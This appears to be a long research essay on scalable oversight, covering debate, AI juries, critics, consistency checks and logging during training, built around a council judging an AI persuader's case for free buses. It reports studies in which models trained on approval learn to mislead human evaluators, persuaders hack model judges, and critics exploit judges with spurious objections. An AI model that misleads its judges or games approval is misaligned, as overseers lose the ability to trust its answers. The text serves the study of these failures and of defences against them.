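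The comparison between the two methods is weaker than it first appears. The debate group started well below chance, so it had more room to improve. Its final accuracy was 9 points higher than the consultancy group's, but at this sample size the margin of error on that difference is about 15 points. The increase within the debate group is better supported.

The voting results also need careful interpretation. The 72 groups never met. Carro and colleagues formed them afterwards from 216 people who had judged debates individually, grouping three people who had read the same debate. The increase from 45.8% to 65.3% is between the groups' votes before and after the debate, so it doesn't show how much voting added. Weighting votes by confidence gave the right answer in only two more groups than a simple majority did.

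In a separate condition, 127 people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after the debate. After the discussion it was 62.2%, although their confidence had risen by another 5 points. Discussion with two AI models instead of other people didn't significantly improve accuracy either. Both results support collecting votes before discussion and being skeptical of any later rise in confidence. Confidence before discussion was more useful. After a debate, 75% of judgments made with confidence of at least 85 were correct, compared with 61% of all judgments, but only 28% of judgments were made with that much confidence.

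Carro and colleagues also ran panels of AI judges, instructing some to start with a true general belief about the topic and others with a false one. In panels made up entirely of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge outnumbered two to one after the debate gave up a right answer during discussion 25.8% of the time and a wrong answer 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. The judges who were right had also started the discussion more confident.

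The pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models. In panels of three, outnumbered judges gave up the right answer 18.7% of the time and the wrong one 25.8% of the time. In panels of seven, the rates were 11.1% and 27.8%. The difference between mixed and like-minded panels was statistically clear only with seven judges. Each judge in the mixed panels also had a different demographic persona, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the models from that of the personas. Requiring like-minded panels to reach consensus clearly lowered their accuracy, from 49.0% to 44.0%.

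These results concern lay people and AI models, and no outside experts checked the statements. Transport economists might hold a correct minority view more firmly, or they might defer to a respected colleague. The experiments still give a tester good reason to record minority views before the discussion starts.

### Juries of AI models

An AI jury would be much cheaper than twelve economists, and a tester could pick models from different companies in the hope that they make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven companies. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters. Their majority was right 72% of the time, but would have been right about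 94% of the time if their errors had been independent. The best single model did almost exactly as well as the majority. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

Kohli estimates that panels of human annotators are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes across three such datasets, roughly twice as many as the AI panel. The human annotators' votes were therefore also far from independent.

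Models of a different design may not help much either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) studied two classifiers that output probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. They checked how three ordinary language models had answered on the 84 ratings where one classifier, Jev, was most confidently wrong. In 96% of cases, a language model had given the same wrong answer, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. For the other classifier, the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

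Human raters had disagreed about many of those items, so some of the shared errors may be defensible opinions. But combining the judges' verdicts never did reliably better than using the best single judge. *SLMJury* (2026) found much the same with smaller models. The best of its ten three-model juries scored 89.61%, against 89.55% for the best single judge, and debate among the judges lowered accuracy.

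None of these three studies included a persuader. The models shared mistakes even when nobody was trying to mislead them, and a persuasive argument would add another source of shared error. An AI jury could still screen out weak arguments before experts see them, but adding more models makes its approval only slightly more trustworthy.

A more modest possibility is to replace one expert with one model. The closest evidence to the council's situation comes from *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), which collected 413 business decisions based on real European cases. A panel of 47 experts wrote the tasks and graded six models' answers without knowing which model wrote each one. Two experts graded each answer, and grading all six answers to a task took around five hours.

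The experts agreed only loosely. The two graders' scores had a correlation of 0.29 on general qualities, such as reasoning and clarity, and 0.52 when they used a checklist of what a good answer to that task should contain. The higher agreement with a checklist supports marking a report on free buses item by item. Both kinds of grade measure whether an answer meets a professional standard, and a persuasive answer could meet that standard and still be wrong.

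Arnal and colleagues also had one model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, grade all the answers. Its rankings matched individual experts' rankings better than the experts' matched each other's. For general qualities, it gave the best model an average of 4.54 out of 5 and the worst 2.72, while the experts gave them 4.14 and 3.04. Arnal and colleagues conclude that the strong correlation is an artifact of these exaggerated scores. That doesn't seem quite right, because the correlation they report depends only on the order of the answers, which stretching the scores doesn't change. More likely, the model graded more consistently than any one expert.

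If so, an AI judge could reasonably rank several arguments, but a tester should be careful about using its scores as a pass mark. The judge overrated the strongest models, and a persuader worth testing is likely to be one of them. It did not overrate the best model on the checklists, which is another reason to use them.

### If experts could be talked into anything

Experts can usually treat being persuaded by an argument in their field as fairly good evidence that it is sound. Research advances partly because specialists take strange ideas seriously when someone argues for them well. A lawyer judging an economist's argument about traffic has more reason to hold back, since a skilled speaker could probably convince her of either side. A persuader that could convince economists of anything would put them in the lawyer's position. They might stop changing their minds, which would slow research,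 or keep changing them in ways unrelated to the truth.

This would make the exposed half of the panel useless as a check, but it would not affect the economists who never read the argument. Suppose four of ten unexposed economists think the bus plan will fail, compared with nine of ten who read the argument. The 50-point difference shows that the argument is persuasive. To find out whether it is also informative, the tester has to check how far the same persuader moved similar experts on questions with known answers. If it moved them 50 points toward true claims and 10 toward false ones, the shift is good evidence that the plan will fail. If it moved them 50 points toward true claims and 45 toward false ones, the tester should ignore the exposed economists and use the verdict of the unexposed ones.

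With ten economists in each group, a 50-point difference has a margin of error of about 36 points, so the tester can detect only large effects from a single question. The tester should repeat the comparison on many questions before deciding how much weight to give exposed experts.

Experts with no exposure to the model may also become hard to find. An economist who has never seen this argument may still use the model at work, read papers it helped write, or talk to colleagues it has convinced. Collecting verdicts before a new model's release would help, but those verdicts would not reflect any later evidence.

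An AI able to persuade experts of anything might still know less than they do, because persuasion and knowledge can advance at different rates. There could then still be human experts to protect from its arguments. Much of the AI's advantage over championship debaters seemed to come from writing more and faster, which does not require knowing more about the subject. A model could out-argue transport economists while they still understood buses better, and economists who had not seen its arguments would then be an excellent check. Once the model also understood buses better, those economists would still be safe from its persuasion but might reject its true claims as readily as its false ones.

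## Adding an opposing AI and training the persuader to win

The council could show its readers the persuader's argument together with the best case against it, instead of keeping experts away from the argument. None of the three readers knew about the two cities where traffic fell, but a second AI with the same knowledge as the first could have told them.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training models to win debates against copies of themselves. Two copies each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which copy gave the most useful true information. One copy wins when the other loses, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

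In one example, two AIs are asked where to go on vacation. One answers Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but the first AI points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveler might not have thought of either point but can judge both.

In principle, an opposing AI could help a limited judge settle very hard problems. Suppose an AI states how many prime numbers there are below a million, and the judge can only add numbers and test one number at a time for primality. The opponent asks for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range, which must add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong too, and the opponent points to it. They then split that half in the same way, and after about 20 halvings they disagree about a single number, which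 the judge can test. Irving and colleagues prove that with perfect play on both sides, a judge limited to quick computations could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, even if solving them takes an astronomical amount of time.

The bus question doesn't divide as neatly, because no single fact at the end would settle whether the plan works. But the missing cities are a flaw that is hard to find and easy to confirm once someone names them, as long as the lawyer can look them up. Irving and colleagues note that two AIs can't usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody sees the coin.

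Early tests gave mixed results. In Khan and colleagues' experiments with science-fiction stories, human judges who couldn't read the story were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after consultancy, compared with 60% unaided. The researchers also made the AIs more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that a model predicted the judge would like best. This lowered model judges' accuracy in consultancy but raised it in debate, as Irving and colleagues would have hoped.

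*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* then tried debate on nine tasks. Debate beat consultancy throughout, but it clearly beat letting the judge answer alone only where the debaters could quote from an article the judge couldn't see. On mathematics, logic and science questions where the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate helped a little or not at all. Neither study trained its debaters to win.

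### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues studied what determines whether an opponent helps, using programming problems and logic puzzles that the judge could see in full. The persuader proposed a solution and argued for it. A critic then agreed or disagreed and gave its reasons, and the judge, a weaker model, decided whether the solution was correct. Neither the persuader nor the critic had to defend a position it judged false. The baseline, open consultancy, used the same persuader without a critic.

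They scored the judges with *macro-F1*, the average of two F1 scores, one for "correct" verdicts and one for "incorrect" verdicts. Each F1 score combines the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that were right with the share of solutions of that kind that the judge identified. Because macro-F1 averages the two scores, a judge can't do well by approving everything.

| Persuader and critic | Judge | Task | Persuader solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from adding the critic (points) |
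|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

The first three gains are statistically clear, but the last two results are indistinguishable from zero. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge received simpler instructions, and this lower figure is probably the fairer estimate. In the three pairs that gained, the critic mainly stopped judges from accepting incorrect solutions. The share of incorrect solutions that judges accepted fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while they rejected about as many correct solutions as before, so the acceptance gap widened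 by about as much.

The size of the capability gap doesn't explain which judges benefited from a critic. The larger Qwen model solved 8.5 percentage points more of the problems than its judge, and the larger gpt-oss model 8.7 points more, yet only the Qwen judge benefited. Elasky and colleagues found that in the pairs that gained, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge at this, and the critic in the smaller Qwen pair was only 0.7 points better. All five models were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that advantage alone was not enough for a critic to help.

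In the pairs that gained, the judges also checked the critic's objections, for instance by working through an input that was supposed to break the program, while the other two judges mostly summarized what the critic had written. Elasky and colleagues read the reasoning behind the judges' correct verdicts and recorded how often the judge had done its own checking. That share fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate for the gpt-oss judge, and from 67% to 53% for the smallest Qwen judge. For the three judges that gained, it was at least 88% in both settings.

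Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the researchers present this one as a hypothesis. Neither condition held in the two pairs that didn't gain, so the experiment can't show whether either one matters by itself. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and letting the two AIs then rebut each other left 94% to 99% of the verdicts unchanged. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant instead of a critic didn't close the gap to debate. The council could therefore start by asking for one independent critique of the report.

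The judges that improved ended up within three points of the critic's score. A tester who cared only about accuracy could have skipped the judge and used the critic's verdict. A judge is worth keeping because the critic might be wrong or dishonest, but these experiments didn't test dishonest critics.

### A check to run before relying on a critic

Elasky and colleagues recommend finding out, before using a critic, whether it beats the judge and whether the judge will verify what it claims. With known-answer questions of the kind the judge will face, a tester could do this in four steps:

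1. The judge marks a set of the persuader's answers without help, and the critic marks the same answers.
2. The tester compares their acceptance gaps. If the critic's isn't larger by a margin set in advance, the tester looks for a better critic.
3. The judge marks a fresh set with the critic's comments, and the tester reads a sample of its reasoning to see how often it checks a comment instead of repeating it.
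4. The tester slips in false objections to right answers and false endorsements of wrong ones, and counts how often the judge goes along with them.

The fourth step goes beyond what Elasky and colleagues did, but it seems necessary. Suppose an unaided judge accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, while the critic endorses 90% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones. A judge who copies the critic will have an acceptance gap of 65 points instead of 30. If the critic later starts endorsing everything, that judge's gap will fall to zero. A judge who checks the critic's comments should keep at least some of the original 30 points. Human judges can make the third step easier by noting which of the critic's claims they looked up.

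The second AI can also work with the first instead of opposing it. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two models look for the exact point on which they disagreed, examine the evidence and change their answers if it convinced them. On expert-level questions, weak judges were right 62.1% of the time after this process and 49.2% after a standard debate. But when the two models agree, the judge nearly always accepts their answer, so the result depends mostly on the models, which Jiang and colleagues assume are honest. The method may well give the council better answers, but it would give the three readers little protection if both models made the same mistake.

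### Judges with opinions, and judges with a few facts

People rarely feel strongly about programming problems, but a schoolteacher who drives to work may have firm views about free buses. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on people who already had opinions. Their 68 participants, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones, judged 121 factual claims about the disease. GPT-4o argued one assigned side in consultancy and both sides in debate, and participants could question it over three rounds.

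| Participants | Right before consultancy | Right after | Right before debate | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 61.4% | 60.0% | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Mainstream beliefs | 63.4% | 55.9% | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Skeptical beliefs | 59.3% | 64.3% | 62.0% | 69.0% |

Debate helped both groups by about 7 points. Consultancy hurt the people with mainstream beliefs, who switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancy sessions and 8.6% of debate sessions. The skeptical group improved somewhat with either method, and the difference between the methods could be due to chance.

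We can also calculate the acceptance gap from the published figures. After consultancy, participants accepted about 84% of the consultant's claims when it was right and 63% when it was wrong, a gap of 21 points. Their initial answers had agreed with the consultant's side 62% and 39% of the time, a gap of 23 points. The conversation raised acceptance of true and false claims by nearly the same amount, so participants became no better at telling them apart. In debate, they sided with the truth 70.1% of the time and with the falsehood 29.9%, a gap of 40 points, up from 26 beforehand.

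Their confidence was also more accurate after a debate. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between a person's stated confidence and what turned out to be true, so lower is better, and someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25. Participants scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, in which they heard only one side, so their confidence after consultancy was less accurate than if they had always answered 50%.

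This is encouraging evidence for debate with human judges, and it agrees in direction with Carro and colleagues' result. However, consultancy with assigned sides is an easy baseline to beat, and the 896 sessions aren't independent because each person judged several claims. Rahman and colleagues ran the same test with AI judges that imitated people with these beliefs, and those judges were right 78.5% of the time after debate. A tester who used them in place of people would have overestimated human accuracy by about 8 percentage points.

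Presentation still sways judges when an opposing AI argues the other side. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged AI debates about detective stories. Changing how one side argued moved verdicts 8.6 points toward that side, whether or not it was right.

A small experiment posted on a forum suggests that giving judges a few reliable facts can make them more likely to side with a dishonest debater. Two copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model debated questions about invented countries, and the judge could query a third copy, which had the full description, about whether particular claims were true. With no queries allowed, a judge of the same size sided with the dishonest debater in 1.9% of 318 debates. This rose to 9.4% with two queries and was 5.3% with five. For an 8-billion-parameter judge, the rate rose from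 18.6% with no queries to 26.1% with two.

Some of the errors came from the fact-checker, which wrongly contradicted the honest debater. In others, the judge confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and then trusted that side more. A judge that knew nothing about the countries was right 98% of the time, so the wrong answers must have been easy to recognize, and the result may not carry over to harder questions. But the lawyer made the second kind of error when she spent an evening confirming the passenger figures. Letting the critic propose what to check would be better, since it has a reason to pick the facts that count against the persuader.

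### Why an untrained persuader is too weak a test

The persuaders in all these experiments were models following a prompt. Training a model to win a judge's approval is different, because the model tries many arguments and training reinforces those that work. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts one in ten arguments for false claims, independently each time. If a persuader could write 20 arguments for the same false claim and knew which ones the judge would accept, it would succeed 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). Training gives a model some of this knowledge, though not all of it. A test with an untrained persuader measures how often the judge errs when the persuader hasn't learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

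Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, were among the first to show this with human judges. They trained two small models, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. They rewarded the first for the predicted approval of human raters and the second for a simple imitation of that approval. Evaluators then judged 250 answers from before training and 250 from after, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each reading question, with the passage in front of them, and ten for each program.

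| Task and source of the reward | Change in human approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, ratings from a public chatbot site | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, imitation of evaluators' checks | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

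Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. The evaluators hadn't become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the reading questions both times and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model. The problem came from the reward rather than from training itself, because when Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being right instead, correctness improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often.

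These were weak models by today's standards, and the evaluators were under time pressure, as raters often are. Nobody told the models to mislead anyone. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had caught deliberately planted flaws in another model almost perfectly, but it did little better than guessing on their own models. A persuader told to lie may therefore be a poor substitute for one that learned to mislead on its own.

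### Training a persuader and a critic together

If training teaches a persuader to exploit the judge's errors, training a critic alongside it might limit those errors. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on competition-style mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). The persuader was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The persuader started slightly below that and soon passed it.

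For each problem, the persuader wrote a solution, the critic wrote a short critique, and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The persuader's reward was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's was the rest. One model learned both roles. The researchers used an answer key only for measurement, as a tester would use hidden questions with known answers.

| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
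|---|---|
| Judge's approval, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge's approval, with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key as the reward | 77.3% |

The critic recovered 45% of the difference between training on the judge's approval and training on the truth. Two points is a modest gain, and the critic's effect after the peak matters more. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy fell and the judge's verdicts agreed less and less with the answer key. With a critic, both accuracy and the judge's performance stayed roughly stable for much longer. Developers without an answer key can't tell when a model has peaked, so they need a method that still works if they train for too long.

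This stability depended on limiting the critic. In early runs without a word limit, the critic's messages grew much longer and it won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues now think that judge hacking is the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players. They also report that in a parallel study by Wells and colleagues on easier problems, accuracy improved while the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. The drawback of the limits is that a critic with 150 words might not be able to explain a subtle fault in a traffic model, though it could name two missing cities.

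In further runs, using a critic that didn't learn along with the persuader worked no better than using no critic. When the researchers weakened the judge, judge hacking began sooner, but letting the persuader answer the critique made up for much of the loss. Elasky and colleagues had found that such replies added nothing, perhaps because their models weren't training or their judges had less to gain. In another run, the researchers instructed the persuader to give wrong answers, but training overrode the instruction because solving the problem was an easier way to win. As they acknowledge, this is a mild test, and learned dishonesty could be harder to remove.

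The most worrying result is that the critic learned to classify solutions accurately when the researchers trained it on the answer key, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the right verdict. It is therefore not enough for the critic to identify the right verdict. The judge must also accept it, which is the second of the two conditions that Elasky and colleagues identified. In mathematics, a judge can at least rework the problem. Convincing the judge could be much harder on a policy question, where there is nothing to rework.

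### Is it the judge's quality or the capability gap?

A developer who wants to delay judge hacking could look for a better judge or train a less capable persuader. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, which also widened the capability gap, so their results can't show whether judge quality or the gap matters more. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate the two by training two very small persuaders, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, against judges of several sizes on grade-school math problems, for a total of 12 persuader-judge combinations.

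The judges' approval rose in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded it, but the persuader's average accuracy never rose by more than 4 points in any of the 12. These are some of the results for the smaller persuader, which started at 33% accuracy:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted late in training | Persuader's accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% | 99% | 9% |
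| Qwen2.5-3B | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 27% | 89% | 21% |

Even the best of these judges accepted nearly half of the wrong answers after the persuader was trained, up from about one in six. The Llama and OLMo judges performed almost identically before that training but ended up 13 points apart, so testing them against an untrained persuader wouldn't have predicted which would do better.

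To check that the judges were to blame, Wang repeated the training with the answer key as the reward. The larger persuader then improved by 5.4 points, so it had made no clear progress under the judges because their approval was a poor reward. The smaller one didn't clearly improve even with the answer key, so its flat results are weak evidence against the judges. But its fall to 9% under the weakest judge in the table is hard to explain unless that judge's approval was a poor reward.

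Almost all of Wang's judges were at least as large as the persuader, but a larger size advantage did not consistently make a judge hold out longer. The 3-billion-parameter judge had a bigger advantage over the smaller persuader than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over the larger one, yet it gave way 3.5 times sooner. Wang counted a judge as having given way once its acceptance of wrong answers had risen halfway from its starting rate to 100%. Judges that were better at ranking right answers above wrong ones before training tended to be fooled less by the end, with a correlation of −0.69.

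This favors the judge's own quality as the explanation, but only weakly. Wang concludes that 12 combinations can't formally separate the two explanations. Only one judge was smaller than its persuader, and it solved the problems about as well as the persuader did. So the experiment provides very little evidence about judges who are badly outmatched, which is the council's situation. Until someone runs a larger version with stronger persuaders, it makes sense to use the most accurate judge available and assume that a wide capability gap will make things worse.

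### What to log during training

Approval alone can't distinguish a persuader that is getting better from one that is hacking the judge. The approval rate is the share of right answers times the rate at which the judge accepts them, plus the share of wrong answers times the rate at which the judge accepts those. In this invented example, two training runs start from the same point and reach the same approval:

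| | Approval | Persuader's accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Acceptance gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 60% | 90% | 30% | 60 points |
| The persuader improves | 85% | 92% | 90% | 30% | 60 points |
| The persuader hacks the judge | 85% | 60% | 95% | 70% | 25 points |

A tester should therefore log the judge's approval, the persuader's true accuracy on hidden known-answer questions, and the judge's error rate on those questions at regular intervals. The error rate should count wrong answers accepted and right answers rejected separately, since a critic that has learned to exploit the judge may mainly cause right answers to be rejected. If there is a critic, its message length and win rate are also worth recording.

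Accuracy has to be measured at short intervals. Wang measured it every five to ten training steps, and some of the judges had failed within 20. The sample also has to be large enough to show a change. With Wang's 200 questions, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 7 points, which could hide the entire gain that Kenton and colleagues got from adding a critic. Asking the same questions every time makes changes easier to detect, provided the persuader never trains on them. If the tester uses them to choose which version of the model to keep, the final measurement needs new questions.

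A model will usually be the judge during training because people are too slow and expensive, but the council's readers are people. A few times during the run, the tester should show human judges a sample of the persuader's answers without saying which version wrote them, as Wen and colleagues did. If people start accepting more of the wrong answers while accuracy stays the same, the developer should stop the run and go back to an earlier version, even if the model judge's figures still look good.

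## Tests that need no known answer

Questions with known answers can expose a bad persuader, but they don't include the question about this city's buses. A tester can also test the bus question directly, in ways that can show something is wrong without showing which answer is right.

### Arguing both sides

Suppose the council asks whether car traffic will fall by at least 5% in the plan's first year. The tester randomly splits 200 residents into two groups, and the same persuader argues "yes" to one group and "no" to the other. Afterwards, 80% of the first group believe "yes" and 70% of the second believe "no". Only one answer can be right, so whichever it is, at least 70% of one group believe something false.

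The same two numbers limit the acceptance gap on this question to at most 10 points, since the gap is 10 if "yes" is right and −10 if "no" is right. The likelihood ratio of a resident's acceptance is at most 80/70, or about 1.14, which would raise a 50% probability to only 53%. Under these conditions, the residents' acceptance cannot be used to certify that a claim is true.

The argument requires exactly one of the two answers to be right. "Will free buses work?" doesn't meet this requirement, because traffic might fall in the city center and rise at the edge, so both groups could be partly right.

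Some residents would also have held their final view anyway, so the tester needs a control group that reads something unrelated. If 60% of the control group answer "yes" and 40% "no", the persuader added 20 points to "yes" and 30 to "no". Because one of those answers is false, it led a net of at least 20% of one group to a falsehood, not 70%. If 75% of the control group had answered "yes", the minimum would be only 5%.

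A related figure can be calculated without the control group. If 80% of residents accept "yes" when they hear the case for it, and 70% accept "no" when they hear the case for that, then at least 50% would accept whichever case they heard (80 + 70 − 100). This group excludes residents who would have said "yes" regardless. The tester's random assignment determined what people in this group believed, so their beliefs cannot have been tracking the truth about the buses.

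In the extreme case, a persuader could bring anyone to believe anything in a calm conversation. The shares accepting "yes" and "no" would both be 100%, and the persuader's success would carry no information about the truth. People usually worry less about a calm conversation than about a rally or a sleepless interrogation, partly because a conversation seldom changes anyone's mind completely, but that reason would no longer hold. If 80% accept "yes" and only 20% accept "no", the residents may be tracking the truth, or "yes" may be the answer they would like to hear. The test can therefore show that acceptance is unreliable, but not that it is reliable. It also doesn't show which side the model would choose, because the tester assigns the sides.

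With several questions, the tester has to find the smaller share for each question before averaging. Suppose 90% accept "yes" and 20% accept "no" on one question, and the figures are reversed on another. Averaging first gives 55% for each side and suggests that at least 55% of one group were misled, when the correct minimum for each question is 20%. The tester can safely average the sum of the two shares across questions.

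*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment of this form that had an answer key, so we can see how much the test would have revealed without one. Online participants answered ten two-option questions and earned money for right answers. For each question, the researchers told the persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human paid to succeed, to push for the right or the wrong option. Another group took the quiz without a persuader.

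Participants went along with Claude 88.6% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 45.7% when it argued for the wrong one. These add up to 134.3%, so in at least about 34% of cases the participant would have gone along with Claude whichever answer it argued for. For the human persuaders, the rates were 85.1% and 35.4%, which puts the minimum at about 20%. A tester could calculate the 34% and 20% without knowing any of the answers, and would be right to take them as a sign that Claude's success was weaker evidence that its answer was correct. With the answer key, the tester could also calculate that participants accepted right answers more often than wrong ones by 43 percentage points with Claude and 50 with the humans.

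In their conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues also had the same model argue both ways, but they used no control group because earlier studies had found almost no change among people who chatted about something else. After the unguarded GPT-4o had raised participants' belief in a theory, the researchers told them that the model had misled them, and another copy rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. This is encouraging for corrections, although learning of the deception presumably made participants more willing to change their minds.

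### Whether the model's own choices agree

The tester can also let the model choose its side and ask it the same question in several separate conversations. One version might ask whether traffic will fall by at least 5%, and another whether it will fall by less than that, stay the same or rise. One request might come from a drivers' association and another from a passengers' group. None of these changes should affect the model's conclusion.

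Suppose the tester collects 100 pairs of answers and the model takes opposite sides in 20 of them. Each of those 20 pairs contains exactly one false answer, so at least 20 of the 200 answers (10%) are false. The true figure could be as high as 90%, because the model may have given the same wrong answer twice in each of the other 80 pairs.

The model's contradictions can also be used to test the judges. Each contradictory pair contains one false claim that the model argued for without being told to. Suppose the tester shows the two arguments to separate groups of judges, and 85% of one group and 75% of the other are convinced. Whichever claim is false, at least 75% of the judges who saw the argument for it accepted it. These pairs may be harder than average, since the model gives inconsistent answers on them.

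Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested four chatbots on 1,000 personal conflicts from Reddit, each in its original version and in a second version told from the other person's point of view. The chatbots had to decide whether the person telling the story was at fault. DeepSeek cleared both tellers in 82.3% of pairs through the interface that developers use and in 43% in the public chat version. If exactly one person was at fault in each conflict, at least 41% of its verdicts were wrong through the developer interface and at least 21% in the public chat.

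That condition may not hold for quarrels, because both people may be blameless. The comparison between the two versions doesn't depend on that condition. The comparison is also a good reason to test the version the council's readers will use. The chat versions were generally more sycophantic across the four models, so a tester could not have guessed the direction of DeepSeek's result.

### Consistency tests and what they have found

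*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) introduced this approach for testing models whose answers people can no longer mark right or wrong. It relies on a rule that must hold among the true answers to related questions, even if nobody knows those answers. When a model's answers break the rule, at least one of them is wrong.

Their clearest example is Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human. On a board with no pawns and no castling, rotating or mirroring the position doesn't change who is winning. The researchers transformed 200,000 such positions, and in 0.09% of them Leela's evaluation changed by more than 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. Even a beginner can see that at least one of the two evaluations is badly wrong. When the researchers searched for failures instead of sampling at random, they found up to nine times as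 many.

They also asked two language models for forecasts. A strong violation of the negation check means that a model's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to less than 80% or more than 120%.

| Share of strong violations | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4, told to answer the opposite question too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event and its opposite | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Same question reworded | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
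| Conditional probabilities | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The last column shows that the instruction nearly fixed the problem it targeted, but results on the other two checks did not improve. Training a model on such checks could likewise fix only the problems they target.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) extended this to ten checks and put them on a common scale. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues treat a model's probabilities as prices at which it will take bets, and calculate how much a bettor could be sure of winning. A model that gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the same election would lose money for certain.

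Paleka and colleagues used events that had already happened, so they could compare the models' consistency with their accuracy. The best check tests whether a model's probability for one event, times its probability for a second given the first, equals its probability for both. Models that did well on it tended to forecast well, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 on two sets of questions. The simple negation check had a correlation of 0.60 on one set and −0.36 on the other. The researchers tested only a small range of models, and better models may simply be better at both consistency and forecasting.

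The same study shows how a model can pass some checks without any forecasting skill. If it answers 50% to every question, its forecasts for an event and its opposite always add up to 100%, and rewording never changes them. It fails the conditional check, because its forecast that two events will both happen should be 50% of 50%, or 25%, rather than 50%. The researchers also built a forecaster that adjusts its answers to remove contradictions. Its forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on others, and they did not become reliably more accurate.

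Newer models have made the simple checks less useful. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models already handle mutually exclusive and nested events well. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven current models for a probability directly, then for the component probabilities needed to calculate it. For example, a model might estimate how likely a news source is to be careful, and how likely its report is to be true if the source is careful and if it isn't. The models passed almost all the simple checks. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the calculated probabilities by only 1.5 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9.

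Potash knew the exact probabilities, so he could also measure errors that consistency checks miss. Within every model, larger inconsistencies went with larger errors. But GPT-6.1 Sol's average error was about four times its average inconsistency on the scale he used. A tester could use inconsistency to choose which answers to check more closely, but the remaining answers could still be wrong.

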